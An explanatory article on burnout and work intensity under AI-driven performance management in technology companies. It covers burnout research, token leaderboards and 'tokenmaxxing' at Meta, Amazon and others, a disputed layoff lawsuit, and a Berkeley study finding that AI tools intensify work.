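# Work intensity and burnout under AI-driven performance management in technology companies

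## What burnout, work intensity and AI-driven performance management mean

AI-driven performance management means judging, ranking or steering staff by their use of artificial intelligence (AI), by output targets that managers have raised because of AI, or with AI systems that monitor and evaluate people. Many technology companies have adopted it since 2025. Software developers were already familiar with generative AI by then. *From Gains to Strains* (Feng, Afroz and Sarma, 2026) reports that 84% of developers in the 2025 Stack Overflow survey used it or planned to.

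People disagree about whether AI-driven performance management wears workers out, partly because they use the terms "burnout" and "work intensity" loosely. Both have narrower meanings in research than in conversation.

### Burnout

The psychologist Herbert Freudenberger coined the term "burnout" in 1974, after watching volunteers at aid organisations lose their energy and motivation. In 1981, Christina Maslach and Susan Jackson defined it as a combination of emotional exhaustion, cold detachment from the people one serves, and a feeling of achieving little. Most research still uses this three-part form. In the 1990s, researchers replaced detachment from clients with cynicism about work in general (Bakker, Demerouti and Sanz-Vergel, *Job Demands–Resources Theory*, 2023), which made the concept usable for people such as programmers, who have no patients or pupils.

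The World Health Organization follows the same scheme in ICD-11, the current edition of its International Classification of Diseases. WHO's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) defines burnout as a syndrome resulting from "chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed". Its three dimensions are exhaustion, mental distance from the job or cynicism about it, and reduced professional efficacy. WHO applies the term only to work. It lists burnout among the reasons people contact health services and does not class it as a medical condition.

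By that definition, tiredness alone is not burnout. Mind Garden, which publishes Maslach's questionnaire, labels people who score badly only on exhaustion "overextended" and those who score badly only on cynicism "disengaged". Low morale looks more like disengagement, since someone can despise a new company policy and still sleep well and do good work. Stress differs from burnout mainly in how long it lasts, so a bad fortnight before a product launch counts as stress. According to *Technology frustration in healthcare*, the first stress response passes, but it can become chronic and lead to burnout if nothing relieves the demand behind it.

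Depression is much harder to separate from burnout. Bakker and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a pooled analysis of many studies, that puts the correlation between the two at 0.80, where 1 would mean that the scores always rise and fall together in exact proportion. In *Examining the evidence base for burnout*, Bianchi and Schonfeld (2023) conclude that burnout is not a coherent syndrome. They argue that exhaustion is typically more closely associated with depressive symptoms than with cynicism or inefficacy, and that stressors at work predict burnout only weakly. They want WHO to delete the category. Their objection is a serious problem for anyone who treats a high burnout score as proof that the job caused it. It matters less for a study that tracks exhaustion and cynicism separately, before and after a change at work, because such a study doesn't need them to form a syndrome.

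Surveys also measure burnout in different ways. A validated scale is a set of questions that researchers have tested for consistency and against other measures. The version of Maslach's inventory for medical staff has 22 questions about how often symptoms occur. A poll that asks "Are you burned out, yes or no?" leaves each respondent to decide what the word means, and the answers don't distinguish exhaustion from cynicism or show how long the problem has lasted.

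*Identification of Surgeon Burnout via a Single-Item Measure* (Houdmont, Daliya and colleagues, 2022) tested a single question that improves on a yes-or-no format by offering five described answers, from enjoying work to feeling completely burned out. The 550 UK surgeons who answered it also completed the full burnout inventory. Among consultants, the senior group, the question identified 86% of those with high exhaustion but only 54% of those with a low sense of accomplishment, so a one-question burnout survey mostly measures exhaustion.

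Measured burnout rates depend as much on the cut-off researchers choose as on the questions they ask. *Burnout* (Edú-Valsania, Laguía and Moriano, 2022) cites a national study of American surgical trainees in which the estimated rate ranged from 3.2% to 91.4%, depending on the definition. Even the full inventory does not show who is ill. Its creators write in the American Association for Physician Leadership's *How to Measure Burnout Accurately and Ethically* that they never meant it to diagnose individuals. Any headline percentage for developers should be reported with the question and cut-off used.

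### Longer hours and denser hours

An employer can get more work out of a week by extending people's hours or by having them work harder during those hours. In *It's Been a Hard Day's Night* (1999), the economist Francis Green calls the time people spend at work "extensive effort" and how hard they work during that time "intensive effort", or work intensity. Intensity depends partly on what he calls the "porosity" of the working day, the gaps between tasks when the body or mind rests.

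A hypothetical developer works 40 hours a week. Before AI tools, she spends 20 hours writing code, 8 reading her colleagues' code, 6 in meetings and 6 waiting for tests to run, tidying files or fetching coffee. A year later, a tool drafts most of her code. She now spends 10 hours instructing it, 22 checking code, 6 in meetings and 2 on waiting, tidying and coffee. She still works 40 hours, but she has four fewer hours of rest and spends nearly three times as long reading code closely, which tires her faster than typing familiar code did.

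Higher output alone does not prove that this has happened. Green writes a worker's performance as *q* = *g*(*s*, *e*), where *s* is skill and *e* is effort, and an organisation's output as *Q* = *f*(*q*₁, …, *q*ₙ, *γ*), where *γ* is how efficiently the organisation runs. Output can rise because workers are more skilled, they try harder, or the organisation runs more efficiently, so a good AI tool could raise *Q* while *e* falls.

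Effort has no natural unit, so Green's *Why Has Work Effort Become More Intense?* (2002) measures it against the amount a person can sustain without losing physical or mental health. In practice, researchers ask people how hard they work, and the answers can change when hours do not. The average British working week, including overtime, fell from 37.7 hours in 1983 to 36.8 in 1998. But Green reports that the share of workers who strongly agreed that their job required them to work very hard rose between 1992 and 1997, from 32% to 38% in the private sector and from 32% to 44% in the public sector.

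The components of work intensity can also move in opposite directions. Lohmann-Haislah, Schuller and Leistner (2026), in *Arbeitsintensität*, define intensity as the relation between the amount and difficulty of the work demanded and the time available for it. They compared surveys from 2012, 2018 and 2024, each of roughly 18,000 German employees. Over the period, the share who often had to keep an eye on several tasks at once rose from 58.4% to 64.0%, while the share who often worked under strong deadline or performance pressure fell from 51.6% to 43.0%. A developer supervising three AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, may likewise have more tasks to track without facing a tighter deadline. Intense work can also lengthen the working day, because people short of time either speed up or let the work run into their private lives, as Lohmann-Haislah and colleagues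 note.

### The Job Demands-Resources model

The usual explanation of how such work leads to burnout is the Job Demands-Resources model, which Demerouti, Bakker and colleagues set out in *The Job Demands–Resources Model of Burnout* (2001). Demands are the parts of a job that take sustained effort and so cause physical or psychological strain, such as overload, conflict or insecurity. Resources are the parts that help people reach their goals, reduce the demands on them or help them grow, such as autonomy, feedback, training and support from colleagues.

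Schaufeli and Taris (2014) explain how burnout develops in *A Critical Review of the Job Demands-Resources Model*. When demands are high, people put in extra effort to keep their performance from slipping, which leaves them tired and irritable. They recover by taking a break, switching tasks or doing something easier for a while. If they keep recovering too little, the body and mind stay activated and exhaustion gradually sets in. A lack of resources, by contrast, keeps people from meeting their goals, and they withdraw from the job to protect their remaining energy. This withdrawal is the cynical side of burnout. One hard month is therefore not enough to cause burnout, which takes a lasting imbalance. This makes the invented developer's week look worse, because the slack and the easy typing had also given her time to recover.

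According to the model, resources also buffer demands, so a heavy workload does less harm to someone with plenty of autonomy. The evidence for buffering is mixed. Schaufeli and Taris describe early studies in which about 60% of the possible pairings of a demand with a resource showed the effect, but a later study of health professionals found it in only one of two samples. The separate effects of demands and resources have better support. In a three-year study of Finnish dentists, demands predicted later burnout, though a one-year study of Australian university staff found no such effect of demands on strain. The model is also very flexible, since almost anything can count as a demand or a resource. For example, an AI tool is a resource when it removes a tedious chore and a demand when somebody has to correct its output.

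Feng and colleagues applied the model to AI in a survey of 442 developers. They measured demands by workload and pressure to use AI, and resources by autonomy and by time and training to learn the tools. Other things equal, developers one standard deviation higher on demands scored about 0.40 standard deviations higher on burnout, while those one standard deviation higher on resources scored 0.36 lower. Everyone answered only once, so these are associations, and strain may affect how people describe their workload. One of the four adapted statements used to measure burnout was about feeling secure in the job. A developer afraid of layoffs would therefore score as more burned out, which makes the measure broader than the WHO definition.

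### Three management practices

Discussion of "AI pressure" at work tends to run together three things that a company can do separately.

Grading people on AI use means that the company picks a usage metric, a count of how much AI each person uses, and managers consult it in performance reviews. Feng and colleagues asked developers whether they agreed that "My performance evaluations depend on how effectively I use AI tools". One respondent complained of being "forced to use AI so a metric can be reported" to management, whether or not it was needed. In the model's terms, such grading adds pressure and takes away a resource, the freedom to choose how to do the work.

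Managers can raise output targets because of AI without measuring how much anyone uses it. For example, a manager who used to expect four finished features a quarter might ask for eight, assuming that AI tools will make up the difference. The developer's week may be no harder if they do, but if they fall short, the developer has to do the remaining work. An AI mandate is a commitment from company leaders that staff will use AI or reach a stated productivity goal with it. It can lead to higher targets, grading on AI use, or both.

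When managers use AI to monitor and evaluate staff, it can affect employees who never use an AI tool themselves. Employers have used software to monitor workers for decades. Green gives the example of call centres, where computers sent staff one call after another without a gap and measured their work rate with great precision. A language model can also read code, messages and meeting notes, and draft an appraisal from them.

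### What a manager's dashboard counts

Most of these practices rely on telemetry, the activity records that software tools collect automatically. For developers, the central record is the pull request, a set of code changes submitted for review before being merged into the shared codebase. In code review, a colleague reads the changes, comments on them, and either approves them or asks for corrections. This takes concentration because the reviewer has to work out what the code will do and what it might break. Once the changes are approved and merged, the dashboard adds one to the author's total. That total is an output metric, a count of what someone produces.

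AI use is measured in tokens, which are pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. Vendors bill by the number of tokens a model reads and writes. An agent that loads a large set of files, fails a test and tries again can use far more tokens than one that gets a small change right the first time.

A week for two invented developers might look like this:

| Dashboard entry | Developer A | Developer B | What else can raise the number |
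|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests merged | 14 | 5 | Splitting one change into several |
| Reviews completed | 3 | 19 | Approving without reading closely |
| Days active in the AI tool | 5 | 2 | Opening it for trivial questions |
| Tokens consumed | 60 million | 3 million | Large files, failed attempts, idle runs |

Developer A comes out ahead on three of the four rows, but no row measures how tired either developer is. Someone also had to review each of A's 14 pull requests, and B may have spent the week doing it. If the company rewards merged changes and token use, A gets credit on the dashboard for output that made extra work for B.

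There are three competing views of what AI has done to this kind of work. The first is that the tools intensify work by themselves, because people with a faster tool take on more and fill their pauses with work even when no manager tells them to. The second is that the harm comes from management, through targets, usage grades and monitoring that turn a helpful tool into a demand. The third and most hopeful is that AI removes drudgery, and that today's strain comes from learning and reorganisation and will pass.

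## How technology companies have tied performance reviews to AI

Blaming management for the strain requires evidence of what managers ordered, and outsiders have only some of it. A few chief executives have described their policies publicly, but most other details come from leaked memos and from employees who spoke to reporters anonymously. A memo is good evidence of what a company told its staff. An anonymous engineer can describe the pressure on one team but seldom knows how managers later used the performance data.

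### Shopify and Coinbase

In a March 2025 memo, Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that "reflexive AI usage" was now a baseline expectation. He then posted the memo on X because it was leaking, according to BetaKit's *Shopify CEO Tobi Lütke tells employees to prove AI can’t do the*. Fortune (2025) was covering it by 8 April.

Lütke announced in the memo that Shopify would add questions about AI use to its performance and peer reviews, which he presented as a way to help staff learn. He wrote that prompting is a skill, that many people give up when the first answer disappoints, and that feedback from colleagues would be valuable. However, he also wrote that staff could try to opt out, but "I cannot see this working out today". Teams that wanted more people first had to show why AI could not do the work. Lütke also repeated an older Shopify standard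 that, in a company growing 20–40% a year, everyone must improve by at least that much "just to re-qualify".

The rule on hiring and the growth standard could add more to people's workload than the questionnaire. An overloaded team would normally ask for another colleague, but under the memo it first has to try absorbing the work with AI. In terms of the Job Demands-Resources model, a resource becomes harder to get while demands keep rising. The growth standard also compounds, so someone who improves by 30% every year performs at about 2.2 times their original level after three years. The memo gives no way to measure an individual's improvement, so the standard may have worked more as exhortation than as a target.

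Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, fired engineers who had not adopted AI tools by his deadline. Coinbase had bought every engineer licences for two AI coding assistants, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, and some in the company expected adoption to take several quarters. Armstrong gave the engineers until the end of the week to start using the assistants and called those who missed the deadline to a meeting on Saturday. He said on a podcast that some had a good reason, such as having just come back from a trip, and that those who didn't were fired (Fortune, August 2025).

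The Coinbase chief executive's own account is strong evidence that the dismissals happened, but it doesn't establish how many engineers lost their jobs. They were dismissed for failing to set up AI tools within a week, so the case doesn't show that Coinbase dismissed anyone for a low token count or low output. However, *Coinbase’s CEO Fired Software Engineers Who Didn’t Adopt AI Tools* (Shibu, 2025) reports that the company aimed to raise the AI-written share of its new code from 33% to 50% by the end of September.

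### Meta's "AI-driven impact" and the Checkpoint system

Meta made AI part of performance reviews for all its employees. In November 2025, its head of people, Janelle Gale, told employees in a memo that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation from 2026. For 2025, Meta would reward employees who had made an exceptional impact with AI, either in their own work or by improving their team's. HR Grapevine (2025) quotes the memo from a Business Insider report.

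"AI-driven impact" could mean the results someone achieved with AI, or heavy use of it, which is far easier to count. Early in 2026, The Information reported that Meta had officially tied performance to AI usage. According to 龙's *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, a Chinese account of the outlet's later reporting, Meta also required engineers to use AI tools and included token use and AI-assisted coding among the hundreds of measures in its performance system. Meta denies that usage ever decided anyone's review.

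In January 2026 Meta also changed how performance reviews affect bonuses. Its new system, Checkpoint, puts employees into four groups and multiplies their base bonus by a figure set for each group. *Meta is changing its performance review to reward output over effort* (Angelo, 2026) gives the multipliers and the expected share of employees in each group, from internal documents that Business Insider obtained. The last column below applies the multipliers to a hypothetical engineer with a base bonus of $20,000.

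| Rating | Expected share of staff | Multiple of base bonus | Invented engineer's bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | about 20% | 200% | $40,000 |
| Excellent | 70% | 115% | $23,000 |
| Needs Improvement | around 7% | up to 50% | up to $10,000 |
| Not Meeting Expectations | around 3% | none | $0 |

The very best performers could receive up to 300%, or $60,000 in this example. Meta planned two reviews and two bonus payments a year. Mediaweek's *Meta revamps reviews with bigger bonuses for top staff* (2026) says the system would start in mid-2026 and quotes the memo's reassurance that "most people at Meta are high performers". A spokesperson told Fortune that the company wanted a simpler system that did more to reward outstanding work.

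Nothing in the scale refers to AI, but managers would be applying it in the year that Gale had made AI-driven impact a core expectation, so a judgement about someone's AI-driven impact could change their rating. For the invented engineer, a step up from Excellent is worth $17,000 and a step down costs at least $13,000. If managers stick to the expected shares for each rating, an engineer whose work stays the same can slip down the scale as colleagues' output rises. Because the system rewards output over effort, as Angelo puts it, someone who has to work twice as hard for the same result gets the same rating.

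### Token leaderboards

The best-known measure of AI use at Meta was a leaderboard that an employee built and the company hadn't commissioned. "Claudeonomics", named after Anthropic's Claude models, ranked the top 250 token users among more than 85,000 employees and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". According to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026), staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and the highest-ranked user accounted for 281 billion.

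Munis prices that user's tokens at $5 per million, the rate for the cheapest version of Claude Opus 4.6. At that rate, 281 billion tokens cost about $1.4 million.

Orosz estimates in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that Meta's 60.2 trillion tokens would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, or about $15 per million tokens. At that rate, the top user's tokens would have cost $4.2 million. Orosz assumes that Meta got a discount but could still have paid more than $100 million. A $100 million bill would equal about $1.66 per million tokens, or less than $500,000 for the top user. These sums don't measure how hard anyone worked, because an AI agent can run for hours while its user is asleep.

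"Tokenmaxxing" is the industry's term for running AI tools to raise one's recorded token use, whether or not the work needs it. Engineers at Meta told Orosz that many colleagues ran an internal agent that used huge numbers of tokens for little result, and that those at the top of the ranking produced throwaway work. One engineer linked some outages to careless AI-generated code. Another, who had worked there for a long time, suspected that Meta wanted the heavy use because records of it could train its next coding model, but had no document to support this.

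The leaderboard disappeared in April 2026, two days after The Information revealed it. A notice on the page said it was taken down because its data had been shared outside the company. Meta told Fortune that the employee had removed it voluntarily, without a request from the company, whereas Orosz writes that Meta shut it down after a backlash. Its removal did not end the counting of tokens, as Meta had a separate, official dashboard for software engineers, according to Munis.

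Meta's leaders also gave staff conflicting signals. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said publicly that the company's best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. His response was "Keep doing it. No limit." In an internal memo that April, according to 龙, Bosworth warned that nobody should use AI tools just for the sake of using them and that token use did not measure impact. An engineer who heard both messages might reasonably have kept their token use high to be safe.

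Fear of low usage numbers also drove tokenmaxxing at Microsoft. An engineer there told Orosz that internal dashboards tracked token use and the percentage of code that AI had written. The engineer was fairly new, worried about job security and had no interest in topping a ranking. To avoid appearing to use too little AI, the engineer added unnecessary work to the day by asking it questions that the documentation already answered, having it prototype features nobody planned to build, and giving it tasks that would have been much faster by hand. The engineer estimated that getting answers from AI took ten times as long as looking them up.

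Salesforce, a business software company, set an explicit minimum for how much employees were expected to spend on AI tools. An engineer described a desktop widget that updated every 15 minutes and compared an employee's spending with that minimum, then $100 for Claude Code and $70 for Cursor, both coding tools. Another tool let employees look up any colleague's spending, and many used it to find the average and then spend slightly more. If enough people do this, the average rises, and employees have to spend more the next month to stay above it.

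Shopify had built a token leaderboard earlier, in 2025, and Orosz thinks it worked well. Farhan Thawar, the company's head of engineering, asked the heaviest users what they were building, which would have exposed anyone using tokens for show. Shopify later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition, and it cuts off access when someone's spending suddenly jumps. This account comes from Thawar, who helped run the scheme, so it is a manager's view. Even so, the design differs from a ranking alone because conversations about the work give engineers a chance to explain their numbers.

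### Amazon's assurance about reviews

Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and early in 2026 it began showing token use on internal leaderboards, according to The Decoder, which cites the Financial Times. That spring the company introduced MeshClaw, which employees could use to create agents that sort email, deploy code or operate other workplace software. *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (Ars Technica, 2026), republished from the Financial Times, reports that employees were using MeshClaw to automate non-essential tasks so that managers would see them using AI more. Some employees said colleagues ran unnecessary activity purely to consume tokens.

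Amazon told staff that counts of their AI tool use would not affect performance reviews. It also restricted who could see the counts and discouraged managers from using them to measure performance, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon employees inflate AI tool usage stats amid workplace pressure*. But employees' own managers, who usually have the most say in their reviews, could still see the figures. One employee told the newspaper that managers were looking at them. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes another employee describing "so much pressure" to use the tools.

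These accounts show why some staff distrusted the assurance, but they don't prove that token counts changed anyone's rating. Roytburg found it unclear whether heavy use earned more than "brownie points". One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated on the leaderboard after management complained that they weren't using AI enough. If this is true, at least one manager used the figures to criticise someone, whether or not the figures affected the formal review.

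Amazon soon closed the leaderboard, saying it had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI. Several employees told 404 Media they suspected Amazon closed it because it was easy to cheat and encouraged expensive waste. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, meanwhile asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI" and to apply it to customer and business problems, HR Brew reports.

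Amazon workers also told The Guardian that the company was introducing AI haphazardly while tracking their use of it. They feared they were training their own replacements and found all this demoralising. Amazon spokeswoman Montana MacLachlan replied that the vast majority of teams reported getting a lot of value from the tools. Both accounts could be true, since someone can find a coding assistant useful and still resent a manager counting how often they use it.

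### Monitoring, and the claim that low AI use cost people their jobs

To train AI systems, Meta also recorded how its employees worked, through a programme known as MCI. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* describes how the programme coincided with the announcement that Meta would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. WIRED reports that the programme tracked keystrokes and other activity on work devices. It damaged many employees' trust in the company's AI tools, according to WIRED's sources, and Meta has since paused it. Orosz (2026) writes in *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* that a successful engineering culture began to fall apart in the spring of 2026.

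MCI's reported purpose was to train AI, not to judge staff. But in a lawsuit filed in July 2026, 26 Meta employees allege that the company used keystroke and activity data, token dashboards and algorithmically assisted performance rankings to decide whom to lay off. All 26 had taken protected leave, such as medical or parental leave. *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) quotes the complaint's central argument, that an employee on leave cannot, by design, accumulate such scores.

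An engineer who takes six months of parental leave may use as many tokens per working day as a colleague who works all year, yet finish with half the colleague's total. A company can correct for this by dividing the total by days worked, but the plaintiffs say that Meta did not account for leave at all. One plaintiff also says a manager warned him that he would be selected for the layoffs if he took medical leave.

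Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026) quotes further allegations about Metamate, an internal AI assistant, and "second-brain" agents that employees had trained. In *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is*, Wiessner reports that the complaint describes a productivity score that drew on keystrokes, screen content, emails and browser history. Meta rejects the claims, saying that people made all the layoff decisions and that it did not consider AI usage when choosing whom to dismiss or conducting performance reviews.

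So far the plaintiffs have not produced evidence for their account. Judge William Orrick declined to block the layoffs, noting that the plaintiffs "were not in the rooms where it happened". With nothing to rebut Meta's statements, he felt bound to accept them for now, but offered to reconsider if evidence emerged that Meta had used AI improperly. Sellers (2026), in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, reports that he also saw "serious questions" in the case. The case was still going on in September. The plaintiffs have signed agreements to settle such disputes in private arbitration, so the public may never see the relevant records.

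Some press coverage goes well beyond the established facts. IBTimes UK's *Meta Engineer Burned $500K a Month on AI Tokens* links low token use to the risk of dismissal, based on "internal chatter" and a post by an X user. It also miscalculates the cost of 300 million tokens as roughly $500,000, when at $5 per million they would cost $1,500.

AI use could more plausibly have influenced the layoffs through performance ratings. If managers marked people down for weak AI-driven impact, and Meta then used ratings to choose whom to dismiss, low AI use could have counted against employees even if nobody checked a token dashboard. This is conjecture. But Meta's claim that usage played no part in reviews is hard to reconcile with its own review guidance, which WIRED reports referred to "usage of AI" until September.

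Coinbase offers no better evidence of a link between AI use and layoffs. It cut 14% of its staff in May 2026, and Fortune's (2026) coverage mentioned the earlier dismissals. Armstrong justified flattening the leadership structure by arguing that management layers slow things down, which is a reason to remove managers regardless of how much they used AI. The strongest evidence that anyone lost a job for not using AI is still the Saturday meeting in 2025.

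AI is also a tool for writing reviews. When Meta announced its AI-driven impact policy, it also offered employees an "AI Performance Assistant" and let them use Metamate to draft evaluations, according to Republic World's *From Effort to Impact*. Elsewhere, a third of managers already use AI for feedback, TechRadar's *How would you feel if AI wrote your performance review?* reports. A manager who uses a chatbot to edit a review still decides the rating. Letting a system score employees from their messages and keystrokes would be a much bigger step, and the evidence that Meta has done so is the plaintiffs' disputed complaint.

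### Which policies companies had withdrawn by December 2026

Companies made the first changes because of cost. Uber, the ride-hailing company, spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months and in June limited each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month (Rogelberg, 2026, *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*). Meta began rationing AI use at around the same time. Parekh, in *AI*, quotes reporting that this followed months of aggressive encouragement to use it. Staff who had worried about using too little AI now had to worry about exceeding these limits.

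On 1 September 2026, Meta executives Maher Saba and Santosh Janardhan issued new guidance telling all engineers that the company "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate ...". Meta also loosened the wording of its review criteria, which now allow for results achieved with "AI or other means". *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (Cornelißen, 2026) treats this as the end of an incentive scheme that had lasted just under a year, but Meta calls it a clarification. Its spokesman Tracy Clayton told WIRED that the company had always judged people by their contributions and had never used labels such as "AI Native" in performance evaluations.

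Some employees told WIRED that the changes were subtle but welcome, because they no longer felt they had to use AI where it made no sense. But their AI use did not fall. Meta was encouraging staff to test Hatch, an agent that operates a computer by itself and uses more tokens than a chatbot. Pearl (2026), in *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing*, compares this to telling a shooter to save bullets and then handing them a minigun. Hatch was optional, but employees believed management still wanted proof that they could use AI well.

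The September guidance did not lower the amount of work Meta expected. It instructed managers to consider the quality of output, the speed of work, and the difficulty and scope of the problems someone took on. It also disclosed that AI agents already assisted with 93% of code changes, according to 龙. When usage is that high, a manager learns very little from counting who uses AI, and a company loses almost nothing by ending the count. The attention to speed may put more pressure on engineers, because colleagues who work with agents set the pace.

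Scott Wu, chief executive of the AI coding company Cognition, has recommended ranking engineers by "how much output they're actually producing" instead of counting tokens. His company sells Devin, an AI agent marketed as a way to raise engineering output, so this advice suits its product. Some employers have set output goals directly, including one software company that ordered its staff to double their output.

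Other companies were still adding AI to their reviews at the end of the year. Stoller (2026) reported in December, in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*, that Mimecast, a cybersecurity company, grades employees on AI but gives no credit for time saved. Employees therefore gain nothing in their reviews by exaggerating how many hours a tool has saved. The rule may also push them to fill those hours, since they get no credit for finishing early and resting. In a survey of nearly 12,000 frontline workers by Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, 42% said that regular AI use saved them about a working day each week. Two thirds of respondents had received little or no guidance on what to do with the time they saved, Rogelberg reports.

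### How common the metrics are

The cases above come from famous companies, which attract reporters, so they can't show what a typical developer experiences. The Adaptavist Group, which sells services to software teams, surveyed 1,000 developers in five countries and published the results in October 2026. Sugue (2026), in *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure*, reports that 58% said AI use was becoming a formal performance metric. In the same survey, 52% used AI more than necessary to meet their organisation's expectations, 47% felt judged on how much they used it rather than on the quality of their work, and 37% feared losing their jobs if they didn't use it.

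The survey suggests that usage metrics have spread well beyond Meta and Amazon, but the 58% figure doesn't measure how many developers have one, because "becoming" could cover a policy already in force, a pilot in another department or a remark from a manager. Sugue's article opens by claiming that half of developers use AI mainly to impress management. The reported figure supports only a weaker claim, because a developer can use AI a little more than necessary and still use it mostly for good reasons. Adaptavist also has a commercial interest. Its DevOps lead, Matt Saunders, warned of "an exodus, one KPI at a time" and urged companies to give developers more time and support.

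An engineer who thinks a low token count could lead to dismissal feels threatened even if that belief is wrong or no manager looks at the count. In the Amazon and Microsoft accounts, people changed how they worked because of this fear. Among respondents who said AI use was being forced on them, 61% reported more anxiety about their careers, compared with 54% of the whole sample. The difference is modest, and anxious people may be quicker to describe a policy as forced.

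At least as many developers complained about extra work as about the metrics. Sixty per cent said employers were asking them to do more with fewer resources because of expectations about AI. Forty per cent found software development less enjoyable because of AI, rising to 52% among women. Thirty-seven per cent said AI was making the job more stressful, fewer than headlines about management pressure might suggest.

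## The view that AI tools intensify work even without orders

People who think AI tools intensify work by themselves believe much of the strain at Shopify, Meta and Amazon would have occurred even if the companies hadn't pushed staff to use AI. They argue that AI makes tasks so easy to start that people take on more of them, and that what people choose to do one month becomes what everyone expects of them the next. Complaints from these companies can't show what would have happened without the push, because all three pushed their staff to use AI.

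### Why cheaper tasks can add up to more work

Most people leave some useful jobs undone because they would take too long. Suppose a developer could write a small program to sort incoming bug reports. Writing it by hand would take her 10 hours and save her team 5, so she doesn't bother. With an AI tool it takes 2 hours, so she builds it. If she has six ideas like this in a month, she spends 12 hours on work she would otherwise not have started. The tool also saves her 8 hours of ordinary coding, so her workload rises by 4 hours, even though each program was a sensible choice that saved her team more time than it took to write.

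If her manager then starts to plan on six extra programs every month, they become the new minimum. Economists call this raising of targets in response to good results the ratchet effect. It can happen without an explicit order. She may hold herself to the new pace, or speed up because the person at the next desk has.

Some programmers say they feel almost compelled to use AI tools. Francesco Bonacci, who founded and runs Cua AI, had no boss setting him a target, yet he wrote that "the more capability you have, the more you feel compelled to use it". *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he ended up with many half-finished projects. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, often works on two or three projects in parallel and gets a lot done, but after an hour or two he has almost no mental energy left for the day. He also knows people who are losing sleep because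 they can't resist "just one more prompt". Enthusiasts like these show that AI tools can intensify work without orders, but they are a poor guide to the typical employee.

### The Berkeley study

The best evidence about ordinary employees comes from Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of UC Berkeley's Haas School of Business. From April to December 2025, they studied an American technology company with about 200 employees. The company paid for commercial AI tools but did not require anyone to use them. The researchers observed work on site two days a week, followed internal communication channels, and held more than 40 in-depth interviews with people in engineering, product, design, research and operations. Harvard Business Review published their first findings in February 2026 as *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*.

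Ye and Ranganathan concluded that people were working faster, on more kinds of tasks and for more of the day, often when nobody had asked them to. Ye told Laura Counts, in an interview for the business school, that the project began without a hypothesis about whether AI would reduce work or add to it. She asked employees what they now attempted that they would not have tried before, and how they felt at the end of the day.

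Employees had begun doing work that used to be someone else's job. Product managers and designers wrote code, researchers took on engineering tasks, and people across the company attempted work they would previously have outsourced or put off. AI filled gaps in their knowledge and gave them immediate feedback. They called it "just trying things", but the experiments added up until some employees were doing work that might once have justified hiring another person.

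Much of the engineers' extra work came from colleagues' voluntary experiments with AI. No manager had ordered the experiments or the extra work, but the engineers were obliged to do it. When a designer produced code with AI, an engineer had to review it and often correct it. Engineers also coached colleagues who were "vibe-coding", which means telling an AI what a program should do and paying little attention to the code itself, and finished pull requests that those colleagues had left incomplete. Much of this help happened in chat threads or quick conversations at someone's desk, which a dashboard of completed reviews would not record.

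People also worked during what had been pauses. They prompted AI over lunch, in meetings or while a file loaded, and some sent a "quick last prompt" before leaving their desks so the AI could work while they were away. Prompting felt more like chatting than starting a task, so people ended up working in the evenings and early mornings without deciding to. In Green's terms, the working day became less porous, even for someone who still went home at the same time.

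Employees also kept more tasks going at once. They wrote code by hand while AI generated another version, ran several agents in parallel, or revived long-postponed tasks because AI could handle them in the background. Having a "partner" gave them a feeling of momentum, but it also left them constantly switching attention, checking the AI's output and keeping track of a growing number of unfinished tasks.

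Ranganathan and Ye argue that these habits contributed to a cycle. AI made some tasks faster, and people came to expect that speed. To keep up, they relied on AI more, which let them attempt a wider range of work and filled more of their day. Expectations rose partly because people could see how quickly others were working, even without explicit demands from managers. One engineer had hoped that higher productivity would mean working less, but found that "you just work the same amount or even more".

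### Enjoyable moments and draining days

Ye was most surprised that people described single moments differently from their work as a whole. When they described moments of prompting and experimenting, they talked about momentum and being capable of more. When they described their work overall, some said they felt busier, more stretched or less able to disconnect.

Both descriptions can be accurate, because the reward for a prompt is immediate and most of the strain comes later. Suppose someone sends ten prompts a day during breaks, spending two minutes on each. This adds up to only 20 minutes of work, and each prompt brings a quick result, but it also interrupts ten chances to rest and leaves ten results to check. Some employees realised only in hindsight that their breaks no longer refreshed them, and in the Job Demands-Resources model, poor recovery leads to exhaustion.

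Boston Consulting Group (BCG) found similarly mixed results in the 2026 survey that also asked about time saved. More than two thirds of regular AI users reported higher job satisfaction since they began using it, while 41% of all respondents reported more mental strain (BCG, 2026). The two figures cover different groups, so they don't show how many people reported both.

In her interview with Counts, Ye says that the extra work staff choose to do doesn't stay voluntary, because expectations gradually reset until it counts as standard performance. Constant switching with too little recovery can also impair people's judgement and lead to more errors. The company may then struggle to tell a real productivity gain from a pace that its staff can't sustain. She and Ranganathan recommend an "AI practice", a set of norms about when to use AI and when to stop.

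### What one company can show

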